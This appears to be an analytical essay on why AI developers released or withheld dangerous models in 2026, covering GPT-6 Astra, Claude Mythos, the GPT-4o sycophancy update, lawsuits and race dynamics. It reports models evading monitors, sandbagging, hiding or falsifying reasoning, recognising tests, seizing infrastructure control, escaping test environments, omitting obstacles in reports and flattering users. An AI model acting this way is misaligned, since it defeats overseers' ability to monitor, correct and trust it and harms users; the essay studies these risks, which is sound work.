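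To test these refusals, OpenAI used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round them. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the jailbreak requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten attempts worked would be

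1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59 per cent.

The true figure should be much lower, because OpenAI also filters requests outside the model and watches suspicious accounts more closely. Relying on refusals alone would be risky.

Astra could also do harm without a criminal's help. OpenAI gave it very hard hacking tasks that offered tempting chances to cheat by breaking into surrounding systems. Astra never tried to cheat this way, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56 per cent of the tests. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told it to do badly on purpose, it could escape detection, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting the company's monitors. Six days later, OpenAI warned in a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not establish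 that the model is reliable in every setting.

Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reports that an experimental version of Astra took administrator-level control of parts of OpenAI's infrastructure during internal testing, and that staff did not notice immediately. According to Sam Altman, the released model went through a voluntary White House review, and officials asked for no changes to its safeguards.

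OpenAI said the new security rules brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work being monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company also accepted that the restrictions would block some legitimate work by people defending their own systems. OpenAI still promoted Astra, calling it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" in *GPT-6 Astra*. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the era of human-level AI had begun, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

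So a developer has released a model that it had placed at its highest level of danger. Whether this counts as knowingly releasing a very dangerous model depends on whether "model" includes the safeguards. Without them, Astra would have been obviously dangerous, since anyone could have asked it to break into a bank. OpenAI released it only with safeguards that it believed reduced the risk enough. If OpenAI was right, a small chance of a very large harm remained. The self-interest argument predicts roughly this behaviour, because the expected loss from releasing Astra would be enormous without safeguards but, with them, may be smaller than the gain.

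### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority or for telling users what work it had done (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). OpenAI was worried about how the model behaved on ordinary tasks, and did not cite a new dangerous ability.

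Jain described a trade-off behind the problem. A model that gives up at every obstacle is lazy and not much use, but one that never gives up may get past an obstacle that somebody put there on purpose. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so the persistence that customers would have paid for was connected with the behaviour that worried the company.

Outside experts mostly welcomed the decision but thought it was a poor substitute for regulation. In a BBC report carried by KBC, Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute called it a sign that OpenAI takes safety seriously, and said independent regulators should check the developers' work.

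OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, just over seven weeks later. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026) reports that in the meantime Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten the first Astra on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had launched at a lower price and scored higher on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The new Astra scored 62 on that index, behind Fable 5.2 at 65 and ahead of Gemini at 60. The first Astra and OpenAI's cheaper new model both scored about 57. OpenAI charged 20 per cent less for the new Astra than for the first.

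We can't tell from this how much the decision hurt OpenAI, because outsiders don't know how well GPT-6.1 Astra would have scored, and OpenAI may have cut the price because the new model was cheaper to run. The company's investors did not abandon it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, though it had put off its stock-market listing until the following year.

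GPT-6.2 Astra is more dangerous than the first Astra because it is better at exploiting software flaws. On recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and V8, it ran code of its own choosing in 53.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.5 per cent for the first Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). The security firm Irregular found that it could exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems, but it failed all 15 of the firm's hardest challenges. OpenAI tightened the default restrictions so much that the new model is less useful than its predecessor even for permitted security work.

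It is less clear whether OpenAI solved the problem that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as the first Astra on most alignment tests but more often failed to mention obstacles when it reported on its work. That is close to one of Jain's two complaints. GPT-6.2 Astra may still report its work more honestly than GPT-6.1 Astra did, but outsiders can't compare them from Jain's statement announcing the decision because she gave no scores. The new model was also better in some tests at evading the monitors that read its reasoning, and it showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. OpenAI released the model despite these findings, all of which it published.

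### The staff who spoke to Axios

A week later, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates and named none of them. Readers cannot tell how senior these people are or how many of the thousands of other employees at each company disagree.

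The sources described models that had become hard, and sometimes impossible, to contain in tests, and gave two reasons. First, reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, so a more capable model gets better at cheating on them, including by getting around safety rules. Second, developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitors. OpenAI has reported a milder form of the second problem in its released models, which makes this part of the account easier to believe.

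Some sources thought researchers could solve these problems. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, and employees of more than one company thought their executives did not understand how serious the risks had become.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. In Mills's account, neither company directly said whether it has a model it believes it can never release.

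Others reacted in line with their existing views. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wanted the public to hear directly from the employees (IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*). Jensen Huang of Nvidia dismissed the fears as a distraction, although he agreed that "we have to shut the labs down" if their models prove unsafe (Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*).

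### Keeping a model for internal use

People at both companies have discussed whether to stop releasing their best models and use them only internally. Outsiders could still benefit, for instance through narrower products for businesses, science and mathematics. A company that did this would lose sales but could still use the model for research, including research on the next model.

Using the model only internally would keep criminals from buying access to it, but would do much less to stop it from exceeding its instructions. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI had not released the main model that attacked Hugging Face, and it had not released Astra when an experimental version took control of part of its infrastructure.

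The sums for release also change if the company intends to use the model itself in either case. Let *u* be the chance of a catastrophe from internal use alone, and let *r* be the chance if the company also releases the model. Release adds only the difference between them, so self-interest stops it when

(*r* − *u*) × *t* × *C* > *G*,

where *t*, *C* and *G* are the chance of tracing, the company's loss and its gain, as before. Take a company worth $800 billion that could earn $20 billion from a release, and suppose that *r* is 3 per cent and people would certainly trace the harm. If internal use is perfectly safe, release adds an expected loss of $24 billion and the company holds back. If internal use already carries a 1 per cent risk, release adds only $16 billion and the company goes ahead. The total risk with release is 3 per cent in both cases, but the company has less to gain from caution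 because it has already accepted part of that risk.

A company that took its employees' warnings seriously would therefore have to ask whether to use the model at all, as well as whether to sell it. The public would also object that, even if internal use were safer, two or three companies would have the most powerful AI systems in the world to themselves.

### Why did the companies hold back?

Concern about danger explains the Mythos decision fairly well. Anthropic made a specific claim about flaws in other companies' software, which those companies could check. Apple, Google and others took part, and a rival has no obvious reason to help Anthropic exaggerate. The Economist thought their participation made the threat credible, and Willison came to much the same view.

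However, Anthropic could be worried and still benefit from the publicity. Material about the model had leaked before the announcement, and Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New Model Is So Scarily Powerful It Won't Be Released* called the leak in effect an advertisement, though its writer was inclined to think it was accidental. Anthropic had built the model and run the tests, and it stood to gain if customers thought the model was brilliant. Its partners would eventually pay five times as much for Mythos as for its predecessor, Opus. Marketing helps to explain why Anthropic announced the decision so publicly, but not why it turned away customers who wanted to pay. It explains the case of GPT-6.1 Astra even less well, because a company is unlikely to attract business by saying that its new model exceeds its authority and is bad at telling users what it has done.

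Anthropic may also have lacked the computers to serve Mythos to everyone. mythos.one, an unofficial wiki, mentions leaked material describing Mythos as needing much more computing power than Opus, and the high price fits with this. If Anthropic's machines were full, it lost almost nothing by withholding the model, since running Mythos would have meant serving other customers less. But a company that is only short of machines can raise the price until demand falls. It doesn't need to select the organisations whose software everyone depends on and give them $100 million of free use. There is little evidence for this explanation, though a shortage could have made an honest decision to withhold the model easier.

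Fear of being taken to court probably played some part too, as the self-interest argument would predict. Huang expects developers to face "incredible" civil and criminal liability if their models do damage. But a company that cared only about lawsuits would also have a reason to test less and write less down, since victims can use its records against it. OpenAI instead published the evidence that Astra had reached Critical and released the model two days later, so any future victim could use that evidence in court.

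Critics can also argue that the companies only delayed release. The table shows the time from each model's first public announcement to a wider release of that model or a similar one.

| Model | First announcement | Wider release | Delay | What the public got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | November 2019 | About 9 months | The full model, with its weights |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 9 weeks | Fable 5, a similar model with safeguards |
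| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | From 3 September 2026 | Just under 4 weeks | The same model with safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September 2026 | 17 November 2026 | Just over 7 weeks | GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor with tighter limits on hacking |

A delay can be very useful, even though the critics are right about the dates. During the nine weeks after the Mythos announcement, software makers could repair flaws that an attacker would otherwise have found first. Once everyone has installed a repair, attackers can no longer exploit that flaw, even if the model later becomes widely available. A delay helps less when users are slow to install repairs, and it would hardly help at all with a model that could design a pathogen, because nobody can develop a vaccine and give it to the whole population in nine weeks.

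It is hard to tell whether concern or self-interest motivated the developers in these cases, because both were reasons to delay. The 2026 delays lasted weeks, the companies could afford them, and releasing the models sooner might have caused a disaster for which the company would be blamed. We would learn more from a developer that gave up a year of sales while its rivals sold something similar. OpenAI came closest to this with GPT-6.1 Astra, but it was selling a successor before the end of the year.

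### Releases that outsiders would not see

Nearly everything known about these decisions comes from the companies that made them. The Dukakis Institute, a think tank, praises OpenAI for disclosing facts about Astra against its own interest, but points out that OpenAI both defines the Critical threshold and decides when a model has reached it. A developer could set its threshold higher, test less thoroughly or never publish the result, and its release of a dangerous model would then look like any other release.

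The four decisions are therefore weak evidence of how often developers show restraint. A company that holds back a dangerous model has good reason to announce it, since people will admire the decision, but a company that knowingly releases one has good reason to keep quiet about the danger. Outsiders might learn of it only from a leak, a lawsuit or a catastrophe. Companies probably also cancel some dangerous models without announcing it, as happens in other industries, but the unreported releases matter more because a cancelled model hurts nobody.

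Outside testers can catch some mistakes. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra seemed slightly worse than the first Astra at some of the biology that could help someone make a weapon. Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found mixed results. thezvi suspects that the model realised it was being tested and held back its best answers. Nobody has proved this, and different tests can disagree for more ordinary reasons. If it is true, OpenAI looked for the model's dangers in good faith, underestimated them, and released it.

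## How can a dangerous model be released without anyone deciding to release one?

Fear of loss can restrain a company only if the company knows about the danger. The self-interest argument assumes that it does. This is probably the argument's weakest premise, because executives learn nearly everything they know about a new model from tests and the staff who interpret them.

### What tests miss

Testers try some thousands of requests, and the public later tries billions. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 requests of a certain kind. The chance that 1,000 test requests turn up no example is

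0.9999^1000 ≈ 90 per cent.

If customers then make 10 million requests of that kind, they will run into the problem about 1,000 times. Testers are much more likely to find it if they look where they expect trouble, but they have to think of the right kind of request first.

A model's abilities are also easy to underestimate, because its performance depends on how people prompt it. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima and colleagues (2022) gave one of OpenAI's released models a set of arithmetic word problems, and it solved 17.7 per cent of them. When they added the words "Let's think step by step", the same model solved 78.7 per cent. Anyone who had tested it before release without those words would have concluded that it was bad at arithmetic. Developers now know this trick and many others, but they can't show that they have found the best one, and outsiders can keep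 looking for better ones for years after release.

The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a warning to investors in Anthropic's prospectus that "emergent capabilities may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed", in which case the company might have to withdraw or retrain the model. CBS News reports a further warning that new models could arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them.

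Tests also stop being useful once models score close to full marks, because they can't show whether the next model is more dangerous than the last. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations have reached this point. The company could write harder ones, but safety work competes with other work for staff and computing power. Eastern Eye reports that safety work used about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic devoted to AI research in a sample week in July 2026.

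### When a model recognises a test

A model could look safer in tests than it is in use, without anything like a plan to deceive. If training rewards good behaviour mostly in situations that look like tests, the model may learn to behave well in those situations in particular, much as some drivers slow down for speed cameras.

Researchers can check to some extent whether a model behaves better because it recognises a test. According to Anthropic's system card (a developer's published account of its tests) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity that went with this recognition, the model behaved somewhat worse in some tests. OpenAI has since seen signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra. In a draft of its prospectus, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential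 risk*, Anthropic called such awareness "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

To see how significant, suppose that a new model has a 10 per cent chance of possessing some dangerous ability, and that tests would reveal the ability 90 per cent of the time. If the tests find nothing, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1 per cent.

Now suppose that a model with the ability would recognise the tests half the time and hide it. The tests would then reveal it only 45 per cent of the time, and after a clean result the chance would be

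(0.1 × 0.55) / (0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9) ≈ 5.8 per cent.

A company worth $800 billion, with $20 billion to gain from releasing a model, should hold it back if the chance of a ruinous catastrophe is above 2.5 per cent. If the ability would certainly lead to such a catastrophe, executives who overlook the model's awareness will estimate the risk at 1.1 per cent and release the model. The correct figure is above 2.5 per cent, so executives who used it would hold the model back out of self-interest alone.

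### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their anger and endorsed their impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually useful because it describes the decision to release the update as well as the technical fault.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this reward favoured such answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting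 sycophancy.

Most of the evidence favoured release. The automated evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. OpenAI's A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of people using the new version with those of people using the old one, suggested that users liked the new version. Some of the company's expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, felt that the new version's behaviour was slightly off. But they didn't call the problem sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style.

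The testers' doubts did not prevail because they rested on an impression, while the case for release had numbers behind it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-release checks tested for it, so nobody could measure what the testers had noticed. Its safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do. OpenAI did measure some kinds of misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deception, but mainly to follow progress over time, and a bad result would not usually block a launch.

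The A/B test was also a weaker check than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users liked and then tested whether users liked it. A flattering model would do well in both training and the test, so the test result added little new information.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

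A sensible person might have approved the launch. Testers must often feel slightly uneasy about updates that turn out fine, and a company that stopped each time would release very little. Whoever approved this model had not decided to release one that encouraged people's delusions. Still, OpenAI called its decision "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches based on such impressions, even when the numbers look good.

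### What the lawsuits allege

Families have since sued OpenAI over deaths they blame on ChatGPT. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI denies this and attributes any harm at least partly to Adam's misuse of the product. Adam died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so it can't have played a part. The lawsuits are about how OpenAI designed and tested its chatbot over a much longer period.

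In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) brought 12 California cases together before one judge. OpenAI supported this and Adam's father opposed it. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the plaintiffs had asked the court to coordinate eight cases, five of them over deaths and two involving minors. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable testing and designed it to make people emotionally dependent.

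By August, a judge had approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). In federal court, another judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). These rulings are procedural and don't decide whether ChatGPT caused a death or whether OpenAI was careless.

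Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count eight more suits from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs within two days in October, after one from Florida in June. The states allege that OpenAI advertised its products as safe while rushing out releases with too little testing, and that whistleblowers had given it reason to know better. If a court agreed, that would suggest OpenAI had ignored a danger rather than missed it.

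Later that month, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, also sued. They allege that GPT-4o wrote her a 25-day plan to stop taking her medicine and urged her to hide the plan from her doctors. She died in February 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that OpenAI called the case heartbreaking, said it had since discontinued the model, and had not yet responded in court. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer app the day after her death, more than nine months after the sycophantic update.

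Some of the claims may fail. One plaintiff, James Gates, alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, but prosecutors dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence. It is also hard to tell from the number of deaths whether a product with so many users is dangerous. At the world average of roughly 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 45,000 of 500 million users would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised the rate by 5 per cent, 2,250 more people would die, and neither the company nor anyone else could detect the increase from the total. They would have to read the conversations, which the company holds.

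### Explaining a warning away

People tend to examine unwelcome evidence more critically than welcome evidence, a tendency psychologists call motivated reasoning. In *Motivated Skepticism* (Ditto and Lopez, 1992), students tested their own saliva for an enzyme deficiency that the researchers had invented. The test strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Students who believed this was bad news took longer to accept the result, and repeated the test more often, than students who believed it was good news.

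A developer can do the same thing with a respectable reason each time. Suppose a test misses a dangerous ability 30 per cent of the time. If the first result is alarming, somebody suspects a fault in the test and runs it again, and the team accepts the first clean result it gets in three attempts. A dangerous model will then pass with a probability of

1 − 0.7^3 ≈ 66 per cent.

The test may have been faulty, as tests often are, but people look less hard for faults in a test that the model has passed.

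Deadlines make this worse. Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski reported in the Washington Post in 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of the original GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date that May. Staff told them that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. Once a company has fixed a date, anyone who wants to postpone it has to justify a definite setback with only a suspicion that the model is dangerous. The company can then easily end up asking them for proof of the danger, when it should be asking whether anyone has shown that the model is safe.

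### Getting used to warnings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, which two rubber O-rings should have sealed. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected the common view that NASA's managers had known the danger and gambled to keep to their schedule. She had suspected much the same herself before she spent years working on the documents.

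Engineers had designed the joint so that hot gas would not damage the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas burned one of them slightly. The engineers investigated, calculated that a ring could lose much more material and still seal, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. Later flights came back with worse damage. Each time, the engineers compared it with the damage they had already accepted, so the change looked small, although the joint was by then performing very differently from its original design. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. Nobody had to break a rule, since the engineers reported the damage and their managers followed the procedure for reviewing it.

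On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA to wait for warmer weather. The coldest launch so far had produced the worst leak of gas past a ring, and the forecast was much colder. NASA's managers objected that a warm launch had also caused damage. The engineers couldn't prove their case, and Thiokol's managers overruled them.

The proof was available in the records of earlier launches. The presidential commission on the Challenger accident found that all four of the coldest launches had damaged O-rings, compared with three of about twenty warmer ones. The night before the launch, the engineers and managers had looked mainly at the flights with damage and left out the undamaged ones, most of which had launched in warm weather. They were also used to meetings where engineers had to show with numbers that the shuttle was ready to fly. An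 engineer with a well-founded worry but no numbers to support it was in much the same position as OpenAI's testers would be in 2025, though with far more at stake.

AI developers are starting to accumulate warnings that came to nothing. OpenAI's models had been escaping their test environments for weeks before they attacked Hugging Face, and the earlier escapes presumably seemed minor by comparison. The Next Web reports a possible example at Anthropic, which used to set its threshold for novel weapons at AI that can "significantly help" people who want to make them. The threshold now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give such people significant help but don't meet the new definition. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but a company that had just got used to models near the old threshold would also find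 reasons to move it, and outsiders would have trouble telling which had happened.

### Knowledge that nobody puts together

A company's employees can have between them all the facts needed to recognize a danger without any one person knowing all of those facts, as happened at General Motors with its ignition switch. OpenAI had a milder version of this problem before it released the GPT-4o update. Some staff had discussed sycophancy, researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, whoever designed the training knew that it used thumbs-up ratings as a reward, and the testers felt uneasy about the model. Together, these facts would have made a fairly good case for delaying the release.

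Suppose that someone can recognise a danger only if they know three separate facts, and that each of the 20 people involved in a release has a 10 per cent chance of knowing each fact. The chance that the group has all three facts between them is

(1 − 0.9^20)^3 ≈ 68 per cent,

but the chance that at least one person has all three is

1 − (1 − 0.1^3)^20 ≈ 2 per cent.

A good meeting can close much of that gap, but this is harder when the company keeps projects secret from most of its staff. AI developers do so for sensible reasons, including fear of theft.

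People who worry about a company's models may also leave. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and Hindustan Times quotes his warning that the labs are "gambling with our lives". The public learns something from a resignation like this, but the company also loses a sceptic from its later discussions. If three people in a team of ten have doubts and two of them leave, the share of doubters falls from 30 per cent to about 13 per cent, even though nobody has learned anything new about the model.

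### Reasons not to look

People suing OpenAI are already using its records against it. Wan's parents rely on OpenAI's published rules for its models. The company told its models to refuse to reproduce copyrighted text whatever the user said, but gave its guidance on medical advice a lower priority. The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the safeguard she needed. Bernard and Hendrix note that the attorneys general cite OpenAI's disclosures about the attack on Hugging Face. A company lawyer who read these complaints might reasonably advise staff to write less down.

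In 2025, current and former Meta employees told Congress that the company's lawyers had discouraged and edited research into harm to children who used its virtual-reality products, partly so that Meta could deny knowing about the harm. Meta rejected the accusation.

If a test might show plainly that a model is dangerous, a selfish company should want to run it, because it could then avoid the disaster. An ambiguous warning is less welcome. Suppose that a test would produce one for a fifth of models, that the company would release those models anyway, and that each would then have a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If jurors who saw the warning would add $20 billion to the damages, running the test costs the company

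0.2 × 0.05 × $20 billion = $200 million

on average and changes nothing that it does. Unless the law obliges it to test, it may prefer not to.

This incentive has limits. Ignorance is only a partial defence against a negligence claim, and OpenAI kept publishing awkward findings about its models as the number of lawsuits grew. But lawyers can influence a company even if it suppresses nothing. The company can leave a study unfunded, or ask a researcher to discuss the results by phone.

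### The most optimistic developer

A mistaken release is more likely when several companies have similar models, because only one of them has to misjudge the danger. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and it soon becomes widely known.

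Let *V* be the true value to the world of releasing a model, which is negative if the model is dangerous. Each developer *i* sees only an estimate, *V* + *e*ᵢ, where *e*ᵢ is the error, and releases its model if the estimate is positive. A dangerous model is therefore released if the largest error is big enough to make one developer's estimate positive, even if the group's average estimate is negative. This is called the unilateralist's curse, and it can happen when every developer is careful and cares only about the public good.

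Suppose that five developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9^5, or 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one releases is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41 per cent.

To bring that back down to 10 per cent, each developer would have to reduce its own chance of a mistake to about 2 per cent.

In reality, the mistakes would not be independent. Developers use similar tests, consult some of the same outside experts and hire one another's staff, so they may all overlook the same thing. The table shows three cases in which each developer has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. In the middle row, there is a 5 per cent chance that all five share a blind spot, and the rest of their errors are independent. The last column shows how often the group would be wrong if the five shared their conclusions and followed the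 majority.

| Source of the errors | At least one releases | All five release | A majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 0.001% | 0.9% |
| Partly a shared blind spot | 27.5% | 5% | 5.1% |
| Entirely a shared blind spot | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Shared blind spots make it less likely that any developer releases a dangerous model, but much more likely that they all do. They also make a vote far less useful. If five developers make independent errors, following the majority cuts the risk of release from 41 per cent to under 1 per cent, but if all five have missed the same danger, they will all vote for release.

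Sharing good evidence makes each developer less likely to be wrong. If exchanging test results reduced each developer's chance of a mistake from 10 to 2 per cent, the chance that at least one released the model would be just under 10 per cent, even if their errors were independent.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position talk to one another, vote or defer to the group. If they can't, each person should imagine finding out that they alone were willing to act, and ask whether they would still trust their own estimate. A developer that did this would sometimes hold back a safe model. Bostrom and colleagues also acknowledge the opposite problem. If any one of the five could veto a release, the most pessimistic would decide for all of them, and the world would lose some useful models.

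### Can companies learn from small failures?

Companies learn from their mistakes. The failure of the GPT-4o update, for example, was visible within days, and OpenAI could reverse it and added tests for sycophancy to its checks before release. Aviation became very safe partly through decades of investigating accidents and near misses. Someone who trusts this process can accept that tests can be faulty and executives overconfident, and still expect developers to discover most dangers before they become catastrophic.

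Fixing faults after release can help prevent a catastrophe when minor failures come first and have the same cause as catastrophic ones. If a fault produces 100 minor failures for every catastrophe, the chance that a minor one comes first is 100/101, or about 99 per cent. If the two are equally common, the chance is one half. The company also needs time to understand one failure before it releases the next model, but Anthropic tells investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier.

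People can also learn the wrong lesson from small failures. Each time a shuttle landed safely with burned O-rings, NASA had more reason to think that burned O-rings were safe. NASA kept making this mistake even after Challenger. Insulating foam hit the shuttle on launch after launch, and engineers gradually came to treat this as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam damaged Columbia's wing, and seven more people died.

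For some dangers there may be no small failures to learn from. If a model helps a would-be terrorist with most of the steps to making a working pathogen and he then gets stuck, nobody falls ill and he doesn't report the problem to the developer. Unless the developer's monitoring flags him, his conversation looks like any other. A slightly better model might help him finish, and people would then first notice the danger when an epidemic began.

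Developers can try to keep the first failure small by releasing a model to a few customers and watching what happens. After GPT-4o, OpenAI said it would sometimes let volunteers try a model before everyone else. A trial with 10,000 people should turn up about ten cases of a problem that affects one user in 1,000, but it will almost certainly miss one that affects one in 10 million. A trial can also miss misuse, because the customers a company trusts with an early version are the least likely to ask the model for a weapon.

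## Does competition change the decision?

A company that spends three more months testing a model, or trying it out on a few customers, gives its rivals three months to get ahead. Competition discourages caution in this way in any industry. In AI, it can also reduce the benefit of caution, because some catastrophes would hurt every developer, including those that didn't cause them. A company that holds back may still lose everything if a rival releases a dangerous model. It therefore has to compare the danger of releasing its own model with the danger it would face anyway, and it may release the model even though it expects to lose by doing so.

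### An example with two companies

Suppose two companies can each either race, which means developing and releasing a very powerful model as fast as they can, or hold back. The winner earns $100 billion. A catastrophe costs each company $1,000 billion, roughly everything it is worth, whichever of them caused it. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if only one company races and 12 per cent if both do. If both race, they are equally likely to win.

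When both race, each can expect

0.88 × ½ × 100 − 0.12 × 1,000 = 44 − 120 = −76.

A company that holds back while its rival races can't win the prize but still faces the 10 per cent risk, so it expects −100. A company that races alone expects 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10. If both hold back, each expects 0.

| | Rival races | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Company races | −76 | −10 |
| Company holds back | −100 | 0 |

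If the rival races, the company does better to race as well. Racing adds 2 percentage points to the risk, which lowers its payoff by 20, but gives it an even chance of the prize, which is worth 44. If the rival holds back, the company does better to hold back too. Both outcomes are therefore stable, because neither company has a reason to change course alone. Both companies would much prefer the outcome where neither races.

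Which outcome they reach depends on trust. Let *s* be the chance, in the company's opinion, that its rival will race. Racing is then worth −10 − 66*s* on average and holding back is worth −100*s*, so the company holds back only when

*s* < 10/34 ≈ 29 per cent.

A company that is 60 per cent sure of its rival's restraint will race, even though it would prefer that nobody did.

If each developer does best by holding back as long as the other does, game theorists call the situation a stag hunt. People more often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is true only when the risk of catastrophe is low or the catastrophe is not much worse than winning is good. If the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 per cent risk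 is enough to make mutual restraint stable, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent is enough. Neither side then gains by breaking an agreement it is sure the other will keep, so the post identifies verification as the hard part.

The next table keeps the same prize and risks but changes the cost of a catastrophe. Mutual restraint is worth 0 in every row.

| Cost of a catastrophe to each company | Both race | Hold back while rival races | Race while rival holds back | Stable outcomes |
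|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | +8 | −30 | +60 | Both race, and both are content |
| 600 | −28 | −60 | +30 | Both race, though both would prefer restraint |
| 1,000 | −76 | −100 | −10 | Both race or both hold back |
| 3,000 | −316 | −300 | −210 | Both hold back |

The threat of a large enough catastrophe stops the race here because the second racer adds to the risk. If it added nothing, a company with a racing rival would face the same expected loss whether or not it raced, and racing would always be better by the value of its chance at the prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a more complex model. It describes a "suicide region" in which firms deploy as quickly as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so, and finds that a larger shared catastrophe widens this region.

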